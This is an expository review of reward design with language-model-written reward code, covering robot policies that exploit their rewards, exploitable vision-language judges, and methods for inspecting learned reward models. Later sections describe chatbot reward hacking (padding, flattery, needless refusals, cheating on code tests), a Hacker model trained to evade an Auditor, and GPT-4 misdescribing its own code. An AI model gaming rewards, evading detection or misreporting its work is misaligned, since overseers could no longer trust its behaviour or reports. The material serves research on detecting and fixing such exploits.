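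If $u$, $h$ and $z$ each have a maximum of 1, a robot that stands perfectly still earns 2.3 per step. A clumsy first step at half a metre per second, with the robot half upright ($u = 0.5$) and slightly off course ($h = 0.8$), earns 2.29 before any penalties. The robot gains nothing from trying to walk until it can walk fairly well. The terms meant to keep the robot safe reward it for standing still, which is the equivalent of hovering here.

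The paper contrasts this with a successful humanoid reward that had a separate term for forward speed, so an unsteady robot could still earn reward for moving forward. DrEureka's reward for the Go1 also multiplied speed by posture but had no separate posture terms, so standing still earned about 14% of the maximum, compared with 40% for the humanoid.

In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of how reinforcement learning trains language models, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) remark that each added shaping term gives the policy another thing to exploit. Even a safety term that prevents one exploit can create another, which may be hard to spot because the robot looks well behaved.

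### Selecting for the wrong behaviour

The hovering arm and the circling agent both score badly on fitness, so a search can discard them. But the search selects a policy that exploits the fitness function itself.

Suppose a robot must push a package to a target, and one in 20 generated rewards teaches it to throw the package instead. The fitness function measures only where the package ends up and how quickly it gets there, so throwing scores slightly better than pushing. Someone who generates one reward has a 5% chance of getting one that teaches throwing. A larger search is more likely to include any rare reward, good or bad, so a search of 80 almost certainly includes one that teaches throwing, and it returns that reward because throwing scores highest.

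Searching longer makes an exploit more common only if the fitness function scores it above the intended behaviour. If throwing an object scores the same as pushing it, policies that throw win about as often as they appear in the search. If throwing scores worse, the search removes it, so searching longer reduces exploits of this kind.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) provides evidence on how selected rewards hold up outside the search that produced them. Its rewards came from a numerical search over 12 weights for an agent's innate drives, not from a language model. One search used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that gradually concentrates on promising values, and another tried random values. Every CMA-ES finalist scored lower when evaluated again. The researchers also retrained an agent on the winning CMA-ES reward after adding an action that resets the environment for free,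 an exploit that the search had never included. The title describes the reward as broken by this shortcut. The evidence is limited because each method ran only once and every random-search finalist scored higher the second time, which luck in selection would not explain.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured how far the best reward from each round of a language-model search was from the benchmark's reference reward, using a distance called EPIC. EPIC ignores potential-based shaping, is 0 when two rewards have the same best policies, and is about 0.7 for unrelated rewards. On the robot-arm tasks, the generated rewards were already at 0.2 to 0.3 in the first round, and over five rounds the average distance rose slightly for all four methods tested. The distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten.

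The distance also had almost no correlation with policy performance. Later rounds trained better policies without bringing the reward closer to the benchmark designers' own description of the task. Many different rewards can teach the same skill, so this isn't evidence of exploitation. But it means a higher score doesn't show that the reward describes the task better.

The same researchers suspect that stronger models will widen the gap between scores and intended behaviour unless the score or the feedback covers how the robot moves. The selection argument supports this hypothesis, but the outcome depends on what the search selects for, as a comparison of two scores shows.

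### Thrown packages

Lee and colleagues compared RDA, whose judge looks at images of the behaviour, with Eureka, which selected rewards by the benchmark's success rate. Both used GPT-5, the same instructions and the same amount of training. In the humanoid package task, the instruction said to maintain contact with the package and push it. RDA's policy did so, but Eureka's policy delivered the package by throwing it. Lee and colleagues report kicking and throwing under the benchmark's own reward and Eureka's.

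The table gives averages over 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm from the ManiSkill benchmark and four whole-body tasks from HumanoidBench. Each benchmark's own check determines success. For the other score, GPT-4.1 rated five videos of each policy, four times per video, on how well the policy followed the instruction, and Lee and colleagues rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1.

| Source of the reward | ManiSkill: success | ManiSkill: followed instruction | HumanoidBench: success | HumanoidBench: followed instruction |
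|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's success check | 0.17 | 0.28 | – | – |
| Benchmark's hand-written reward | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | slightly above RDA | 0.47 |
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

On the tabletop tasks, RDA and Eureka were close on both success and instruction-following, plausibly because a short task such as plugging in a charger offers few ways to succeed without following the instructions. The humanoid tasks offer many such ways, and on them Eureka succeeded about as often as RDA but followed the instructions much less closely. The gap in instruction-following was widest on the package task, where RDA's final policy scored 0.68, Eureka's 0.28 and the hand-written reward's 0.08.

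Lee and colleagues tested how much each part of RDA contributed on the charger and package tasks. Plain Eureka scored 0.31 for following the instruction and 0.50 for success. Starting each policy from the best one so far raised these scores to 0.35 and 0.55, and adding analysis of images of the behaviour raised them to 0.82 and 0.83. Nearly all the improvement in following instructions therefore came from the image analysis. That analysis affected both which reward was selected and what feedback the model received, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

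The comparison may favour RDA because GPT-5 chose its rewards and GPT-4.1 graded the results, and two models from the same developer may share blind spots. If both mistook forearms for hands, for example, RDA's search would produce pushing with the forearms and the grader would rate it highly. Lee and colleagues did not have people check the ratings. A throw would be hard to mistake for a push, though, so the main finding probably stands.

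### Two raters and 257 clips

In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated 257 video clips of policies from the methods they had compared, covering 22 tasks. They scored each clip out of five for completion, meaning whether the robot had done the task. They also scored most clips for naturalness, meaning whether the robot had done the task the way they expected. They did not know which method had produced a clip, but they knew the purpose of the study.

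The next table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores for the same clips, both rescaled to between 0 and 1. The last column is a rank correlation, which would be 1 if people and the benchmark put the clips in the same order.

| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (Meta-World) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
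| Standard control (MuJoCo) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Helping a patient (Assistax) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid (HumanoidBench) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two weak correlations have different causes. On the care tasks, the raters scored the policies too highly because the arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right spot. On the humanoid tasks, the benchmark's reward gave scores that were too high because it favours an upright body that moves forward, even though the raters did not regard the motion as walking or crawling.

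The nine humanoid policies that earned at least 75% of the reference reward all flailed their limbs wildly, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To test whether the cause was reinforcement learning or the reward itself, the researchers wrote two controllers by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies. Controllers that make no serious attempt at the task can therefore exploit the reward that Eureka and most of the other methods used to select humanoid policies.

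The care robot that pressed on a patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons shows the same problem with higher stakes. The researchers cite an international standard for robots that work near people and say that the force would cause severe pain. Assistax has a reward for the patient's preferences, separate from the reference reward, and the policy scored poorly on it. The simulator could have revealed the problem during the search, but the score used to choose the policy left out most of the relevant information. The researchers did not test the obvious fix of adding the preference reward to that score.

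The study is small, with two authors rating clips from their own project. Their ratings agreed well on completion (a correlation of 0.83, from only 24 clips that both rated) but less well on naturalness (0.54, from only 17). The finding about humanoids is more solid. Of the 73 naturalness ratings for humanoid tasks, 70 were the lowest possible, and the raters marked all 73 as high-confidence. They were highly confident in only 60% of their naturalness ratings for the robot arms.

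Unnatural success was also uncommon outside the humanoid tasks. Across the whole study, the raters gave 75 clips a high score for completion, and only 11 of these (15%) had a low score for naturalness. The two ratings were strongly correlated (0.83), so the raters may not have separated the two questions clearly.

### Exploiting the judge

A judge that looks at the behaviour seems like the natural remedy when a fitness function can't detect flailing or throwing, and RDA's results support this. But the judge also produces a score, which has its own weaknesses.

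The same study compared completion ratings from human raters with those from Claude Opus 5, which judges policies in two of the benchmark's methods. The human ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.23 on average, whether the policy had scored low, medium or high. The model was as accurate as people on low-scoring policies and slightly more accurate on medium-scoring ones, but its average error nearly doubled to 0.42 on high-scoring ones. The judge is therefore least reliable when a search has to choose between a good policy and a very good one.

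Some of that error may come from the judge correctly giving low scores to flailing humanoids that the benchmark scores highly. But the human raters also disagreed with the benchmark about those humanoids, and their overall error on high-scoring policies was only about half as large as the judge's.

Some mistakes came from the information the judge was given. The judge had scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, which the researchers noticed only when people looked at the clips. The researchers then rendered those clips again from better angles. They also found inaccurate task descriptions. They advise giving the judge whatever the video can't show, such as the robot's speed when the task is about speed.

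The Gran Turismo experiments support that advice. Ma and colleagues found that their judge agreed with people 74% of the time, but this fell to 71% when it received only data such as positions, and to 63% when it received only video. Random choice would give 50% and people agreed with each other 79% of the time, so video alone brought the judge less than halfway from chance to human agreement.

Some of their drivers also took illegal shortcuts, so the researchers limited time off the track as well as contact with other cars. Such limits cover only exploits that someone has already noticed. The researcher's written comments after each round were a broader remedy, since most searches without them ended with a driver that broke the limits.

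In RDA and the Gran Turismo system, the judge chooses among at most a few dozen policies, so a policy benefits from the judge's errors only by luck. The risk is much greater when the judge's score is the reward, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the judge wrongly accepts. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) tested this by asking a vision-language model at each point whether a robot had completed its task and training a policy on the answers alone. In the Assemble-Nut task, the model often answered yes before the robot had finished. The reward rose during training, but the policy never succeeded. The proposed remedy, Demo2Reward, uses demonstrations of the task to improve the judge's prompt.

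Skalse and colleagues mention an older case in which a robot appeared to be holding an object because it had placed itself between the object and the camera. This error would not affect reward code that reads the object's position from the simulator, since such code doesn't use the camera. A search can limit how far a policy exploits a vision-language model's errors by using such code for training and the model only for selection.

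People can check the judge's decisions, but the human study gives little help in choosing which ones to check, because the raters' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. On average, their ratings differed from the benchmark score by 0.19 when their confidence was high, 0.32 when it was medium and 0.27 when it was low. The differences between these figures are too small for firm conclusions, but they suggest that reviewing only the cases a rater is unsure about would miss many errors.

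## Whether reward code is easier to inspect than a learned reward model

People found the thrown packages and the flailing humanoids by watching trained policies. Finding such problems by reading the reward before training would take far less compute, and the developers of several systems give this as a reason for writing rewards as code. Ma and colleagues call Eureka's rewards "white-box" and rewards learned from demonstrations "non-interpretable black-box reward functions". Lee and colleagues also call reward code interpretable, and say that learned reward models take a lot of compute to run in parallel simulators and are hard to correct once they go wrong.

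Neither paper defines "interpretable" or tests the claim. An engineer who inspects a reward might want to do any of four things:

- read it and see what it rewards
- predict how a policy trained on it will behave
- find the cause when a policy fails
- repair the fault

Code makes reading, fault-finding and repair easier, but it helps much less with prediction.

### Reading the program

Generated rewards are short and use descriptive variable names such as `drawer_opening`. The best ones in Text2Touch had 24 to 43 lines. Anyone with the simulator can trace how each term contributes to the reward in a given state. A learned reward model can also score any state, but it computes the score with a neural network whose weights have no descriptive names.

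Code can still be hard to read. Ma and colleagues found that human-written rewards were often less interpretable than Eureka's, and they removed unneeded variables from the human-written code before showing it to GPT-4.

Names and comments can also mislead. One of Eureka's rewards for turning a cube contains the rotation term that treats a cube half a turn off like one in the right pose. The comment beside it reads "Make sure the q_dist is in the range [0, 1]", but the line produces values from −1 to 0.5. If both quaternion signs are equally likely, then in about 30% of random poses the term rises as the cube turns away from its target.

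The same program has a second fault, in the term that should keep the fingertips near the cube. For a fingertip at distance $d$ within 10 centimetres, the term is $e^{-10d}$, with $d$ in metres, which falls with distance as it should. For a fingertip farther away, the program multiplies the distance by zero, so the term becomes $e^0 = 1$, its highest value. A separate penalty of 0.5 applies if any fingertip is more than 10 centimetres away. With the rotation term at 1, the totals are:

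| Position of the five fingertips | Distance term | Penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 5 cm | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 |
| All at 9 cm | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Four at 5 cm, one beyond 10 cm | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| All beyond 10 cm | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The program rewards a hand more for moving all its fingers away from the cube than for keeping every fingertip 9 centimetres from it. Once one finger is too far away, moving the others away also increases the reward. The names `distance_reward` and `distance_penalty` don't reveal either fault. A reader can find both without a training run, but only by working through the geometry and arithmetic. The policy trained on this program still scored 1.45 on a scale where 1 is human level.

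Even a correct reading shows only what the program rewards, which may differ from what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a written reward is only evidence about the designer's goal and should be interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. If a designer wrote a walking reward for a robot on dry floors, the lack of a term for ice doesn't mean they would accept falls on ice. The paper's method infers the likely goals from the reward and the training environment, then plans cautiously where those goals conflict. For a generated reward, the corresponding evidence would be the task description and the simulator code in the prompt.

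### Predicting the behaviour

The experiment by Booth and colleagues, described at the start, shows that people can badly misjudge what behaviour a reward will produce, even when the reward is easy to read. The reward was only four numbers, yet just over half of the participants submitted one whose best policy failed in at least one layout of the game.

Trial and error gives only limited protection, because it tests a reward with one learner and one set of conditions. The reward may then suit only that learner and those conditions, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. Their ranking of thousands of rewards showed that a reward tuned at one discount factor can do badly at another. The reward's four numbers are the same in both cases, so a person reading them would not see the difference.

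Predicting an agent's behaviour takes more information than the reward function contains. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined ten publications on self-driving cars and found that only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. The researchers had to write to the other publications' authors for the missing details.

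The time step is easy to overlook. A discount factor of 0.99 gives an average horizon of about 100 steps, which is 2 seconds of motion if each step lasts 0.02 seconds and 10 seconds if each lasts 0.1 seconds. With the same reward code, a car could learn to brake late with the shorter step and early with the longer one.

The behavior a reward produces also depends on the physics and the learning algorithm, so reading the code is not enough to predict it. A reader could have approved every term in Eureka's first reward for the Go1 robot, but the robot still learned to drag its hip along the ground. Learned reward models have the same problem.

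### Comparing a reward with a trusted one

Someone who can't predict a reward's effects might compare it with one known to work. Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with human-written ones, and the correlations, described earlier, were mostly weak. Two of the better-performing rewards had negative correlations, of −0.26 for the cube program above and −0.30 for a program for opening a cabinet drawer.

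Ma and colleagues suggest that such rewards may follow new, counterintuitive design principles, but the code suggests simpler explanations. The cube program has two mistakes, either of which could lower its correlation with a correct reward. In the cabinet program, the drawer term is much larger than the others, so the correlation depends almost entirely on the steps when the drawer was wide open.

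Two rewards can also have a low correlation and the same best policy. For example, adding potential-based shaping to a sparse reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but the new reward varies across all the steps where the sparse one is zero, so the two can be nearly uncorrelated.

EPIC, the distance that Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2021), deals with this by removing the shaping first. It replaces each reward $R$ with a standardised version:

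$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $s$, $a$ and $s'$ are the current state, the action and the next state. The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random, and the expectation averages over them. If someone adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to $R$, the extra terms cancel in $C(R)$, provided that $S$ and $S'$ come from the same distribution. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards and converts it to a distance:

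$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Rewards that differ only in shaping and positive scale have $\rho = 1$ and a distance of 0. Unrelated rewards have $\rho = 0$ and a distance of about 0.71.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used the EPIC distance to compare generated rewards with the benchmarks' reference rewards. For each task, it sampled 1,024 transitions from a competent policy and measured the best reward from each round of four search methods. On the Meta-World robot-arm tasks, rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD were about 0.2 from the reference reward, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92. Rewards from the Gran Turismo method were about 0.3 away, and random rewards were 0.65 away. On four standard control tasks, the distances were between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards.

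These rewards look much closer to human ones than Eureka's did in 2023, but the two measurements differ. Ma and colleagues used raw rewards and all the experience from training, including the clumsy early stages. The newer study removed the shaping, looked only at states that a successful policy visits, and had a much stronger model write the rewards. The newer study also acknowledges that the model may have seen information about these public benchmarks in its training data.

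This distance barely correlated with policy performance. The rank correlation was −0.08 on the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 on the control tasks, though it ranged from −0.4 to +0.4 on individual tasks. One reason may be that the study measured only the winning reward from each round, which left out the worst ones. Distance might better separate useless rewards from good ones.

Sampling only from a competent policy also limits what EPIC can detect. A successful arm spends little time hovering above a hole, so a function that rewards hovering too much could still have a very small EPIC distance from the reference. A small distance is therefore weak evidence that a reward has no loophole. A reviewer could instead sample states from the policy trained on the suspect reward, but only after the training run is over.

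*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric that evaluates a reward function without a second reward, by comparing a person's preferences between sets of trajectories with those the reward function implies. According to the paper, the result is unreliable if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. This kind of check treats the reward as a black box, so it works equally well for code and for a neural network.

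### Finding the fault

Code has a clearer advantage after something has gone wrong. For example, Ma and colleagues gave Eureka a human-written reward to improve. The task was for two robot hands to bring a kettle's spout to a bucket, and the policy trained on that reward succeeded 11% of the time.

For each hand, the reward code added up the fingertips' distances to the handle and subtracted the total. When both totals were below 0.7, it added a bonus of $0.5 - 2s$, where $s$ is the distance in metres from the spout to the bucket. The bonus is negative when the spout is more than 25 centimetres away, so with the spout 40 centimetres away, moving both hands close enough to the handles to start pouring triggered a penalty of 0.3 per step.

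The training report fits this explanation. The bonus stayed between −0.06 and 0.12, and the sum for the left hand averaged 0.88, above the threshold. The policy may have learned to keep that hand just far enough away to avoid the penalty. A person with the code and the report can work this out in minutes, while a learned reward model with the same flaw would only output a lower score for a promising grasp.

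GPT-4 did not identify this cause. It wrote that the bonus was small and success was near zero, and proposed to "slightly adjust" the bonus. A reader of that explanation would not have learned that the old bonus could act as a penalty. The new bonus, $5(1 - 2s)$, is positive when the spout is within 50 centimetres, double the old distance. GPT-4 also changed how the hand distances counted. The success rate rose to 91%, and the wider range probably helped.

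In another case, GPT-4 missed faults in code it had just written. Its first program for turning the cube had the quaternion bug and the unused temperature variable described earlier. GPT-4 wrongly wrote in its summary that the program scaled the reward with that variable. After receiving the training report, it called the rotation term "mostly adequate" and added the inverted spin penalty, which it described as a penalty for large angular velocities. Anyone who relied on these summaries would have believed that the temperature setting worked and that the reward penalized fast spinning.

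These examples come from one old model, so they are little evidence of how well current models find faults, and they don't show how often people find them. In the main studies described so far, people judged videos of behaviour, including the 20 students who compared Eureka's two humanoids and the two raters who scored 257 clips. The closest to a test of code reading is the case, described earlier, in which a person noticed only one of the two height terms that GPT-4 had dropped from the humanoid reward.

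Logs of the reward components help narrow down a fault, but they can't always distinguish one failure from another. Lee and colleagues argue that Eureka's statistics can look the same for very different behaviours. If a reward contains only the package's distance from the target, throwing the package and pushing it may produce nearly identical logs. In the cube program, the rotation term stayed between 0.30 and 0.34 after the first checkpoint, while consecutive successes rose from 0.83 to 8.83. Under Eureka's instructions, such a flat component would count as one the learner can't improve. It probably stayed flat because each success brings a new target, which resets the term.

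Unit tests could catch some of these faults before training. One test would negate the cube's quaternion, which leaves its pose unchanged, and check that the reward stays the same. The first cube program would fail, because its rotation term drops from 1 to almost 0. A second test would check that the spin penalty is larger at 2.5 radians per second than at 0.6. Both run in a fraction of a second. The benchmark study checks only that the code runs, that it returns finite numbers, and how an expert compares with a random policy.

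An engineer could run the same two tests on a learned reward model that takes the simulator's state as input, though in both cases somebody has to think of the tests first. When reward code fails a test, the engineer can evaluate each line until the wrong value appears. A failed test on a network shows that the score is wrong, but the engineer has to find the cause by other means.

### Repairing the reward

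Most of the faults described here can be fixed with short edits. The quaternion bug and the inverted spin penalty each need a one-line change that leaves the other reward terms as they are. Correcting a learned reward model usually means collecting more comparisons or demonstrations and retraining it, which can change its scores for behaviour it already judged accurately.

A language model may make large edits to reward code. In the kettle example, GPT-4 changed the bonus, the distance terms and all the weights at once, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. It also dropped useful terms from the humanoid reward while adding others. Another advantage of code is that a line-by-line comparison of the two versions reveals such losses, but only if someone makes the comparison.

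Correctly fixing an error in reward code can also make the policy worse. The inverted spin penalty appeared in a reward that scored higher than its predecessor, and the learner's settings may suit a faulty reward better than a corrected one. Checking whether a fix helps requires training a new policy.

### How researchers inspect learned reward models

Learned reward models are easier to inspect than when the Eureka paper called them black boxes. Most of the new inspection methods come from work on chatbots, where a reward model learns from people's choices between answers and then provides the reward for training the chatbot. These models tend to favour long answers, agreement with the user and needless refusals.

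*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a reward from the chatbot's behaviour, without access to the original reward model. A new network is given five answers to the same prompt, one from the chatbot after the training and four from before it, and learns to give the trained chatbot's answer the highest score. It therefore gives high scores to whatever the training made more common.

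A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, then splits the new network's internal activity into many features, of which only a few are active for any one answer. Because the last layer of the scoring network is linear, the score becomes approximately a weighted sum:

$$\hat{R} = \sum_i \omega_i f_i + c$$

Here $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is, $\omega_i$ is its weight and $c$ is a constant. This has the same form as a generated reward program, except that the program's components have names and the features initially do not. GPT-4o names each feature after reading the 100 text passages that activate it most.

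To find the features behind reward hacking, the researchers took a small set of known exploits and looked for features that contributed unusually heavily to their scores. They found 22 such features for padded answers, grouped into elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding, and 19 for excessive caution, including stock refusals and hedging phrases.

The combined score of these features is higher for a randomly chosen exploit than for a randomly chosen ordinary answer 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the type of exploit. Length alone achieves 79% on padded answers. The paper's introduction gives the reconstruction's rank correlation with the true reward as at least 0.89 in every test, but the results range from 0.81 to 0.89.

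The method can also be used to correct the reward. The researchers trained the chatbot further on a reward that subtracted the suspect features. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, and refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. This suggests that learned rewards are not hard to correct, at least when the faults are known.

The method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the exploit, so it can't look for one that nobody has anticipated. It also starts only after the training run is over. In contrast, a reader can examine a reward program before anyone has trained on it, and without an example of its failure.

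Another method, from *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), searches for exploits by training a language model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a fixed reward model. A small network, the Auditor, learns to use the reward model's internal activity to tell the Hacker's exploits from good answers. The Hacker also earns reward for avoiding detection, so each pushes the other to improve.

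The researchers tested the Auditor on 500 good answers and 500 exploits, all with high scores from the reward model. The table gives the average score for each group.

| Source of the score | Good answers | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 reading the answers | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor reading the reward model's activity | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The reward model's activity therefore contains information about exploits that its final score leaves out. But the good answers came from the original preference data, so the Auditor may have partly learned to recognise where an answer came from. When the Auditor was used to reduce the reward for suspected exploits, cheating on programming tests fell from 56.9% to 18.4% for one model, and the share of correct solutions rose slightly.

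An Auditor trained on flattery also worked fairly well on padded answers, but one trained on either did little better than chance at detecting cheating in code. The method needs access to the reward model's internals, and it misses faults that come from the preference data. It also returns a probability for each answer without a reason, so an engineer learns which answers to distrust but can't read what the reward model rewards.

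Neither method has a published counterpart for robots, and it is unclear how well either would carry over. Text is easy to label because a person or a language model can read 100 passages and see that they all contain hedging, but a feature in a robot's reward model might respond to a combination of joint angles that has no everyday name.

Learned reward models can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, and inspecting their features doesn't fix this. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that many become unreliable on unfamiliar subjects, difficulty levels or formats. They add that a model's accuracy at picking the better answer may not match its usefulness in training. A reward program can also give absurd values in unfamiliar states, but a reader can work out in advance what they will be. For example, the cabinet program's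 drawer term grows exponentially as long as the drawer keeps opening.

Some newer reward models write a critique before giving a score, which makes them easier to read. But GPT-4 has written mistaken summaries of its own code, so a reward model's critique may not accurately describe how it reached the score.

### Programs that nobody reads

Searches produce far more reward programs than people can check. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, each full-budget method trained 7,200 policies for the main comparison, one for each reward program. Reading one method's programs at five minutes each would take 600 hours.

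A user needs to read only the program that the search returns, which is feasible in an afternoon. But the search chose that program because its policy scored well, and if the policy exploits the score, the code may still look ordinary. For example, a policy rewarded for moving a package towards its target might throw it. To foresee this, the reader has to notice that the code lacks a term for keeping hold of the package, which is harder than spotting a wrong term.

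The code may also be only part of the objective. RDA's rewards are ordinary programs, but GPT-5 decides which one to keep, and the reward code doesn't show GPT-5's standards. According to Lee and colleagues, other systems add a term from CLIP, a neural network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. A line that rewards the match between the camera image and "a person running" is easy to read, but which images earn the reward depends on CLIP's weights. Methods for inspecting learned models are then relevant to the program too.

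According to the benchmark study, vision-language models may eventually produce reward values without writing a program. The reward would then be a learned model again, with no code for an engineer to read or edit.
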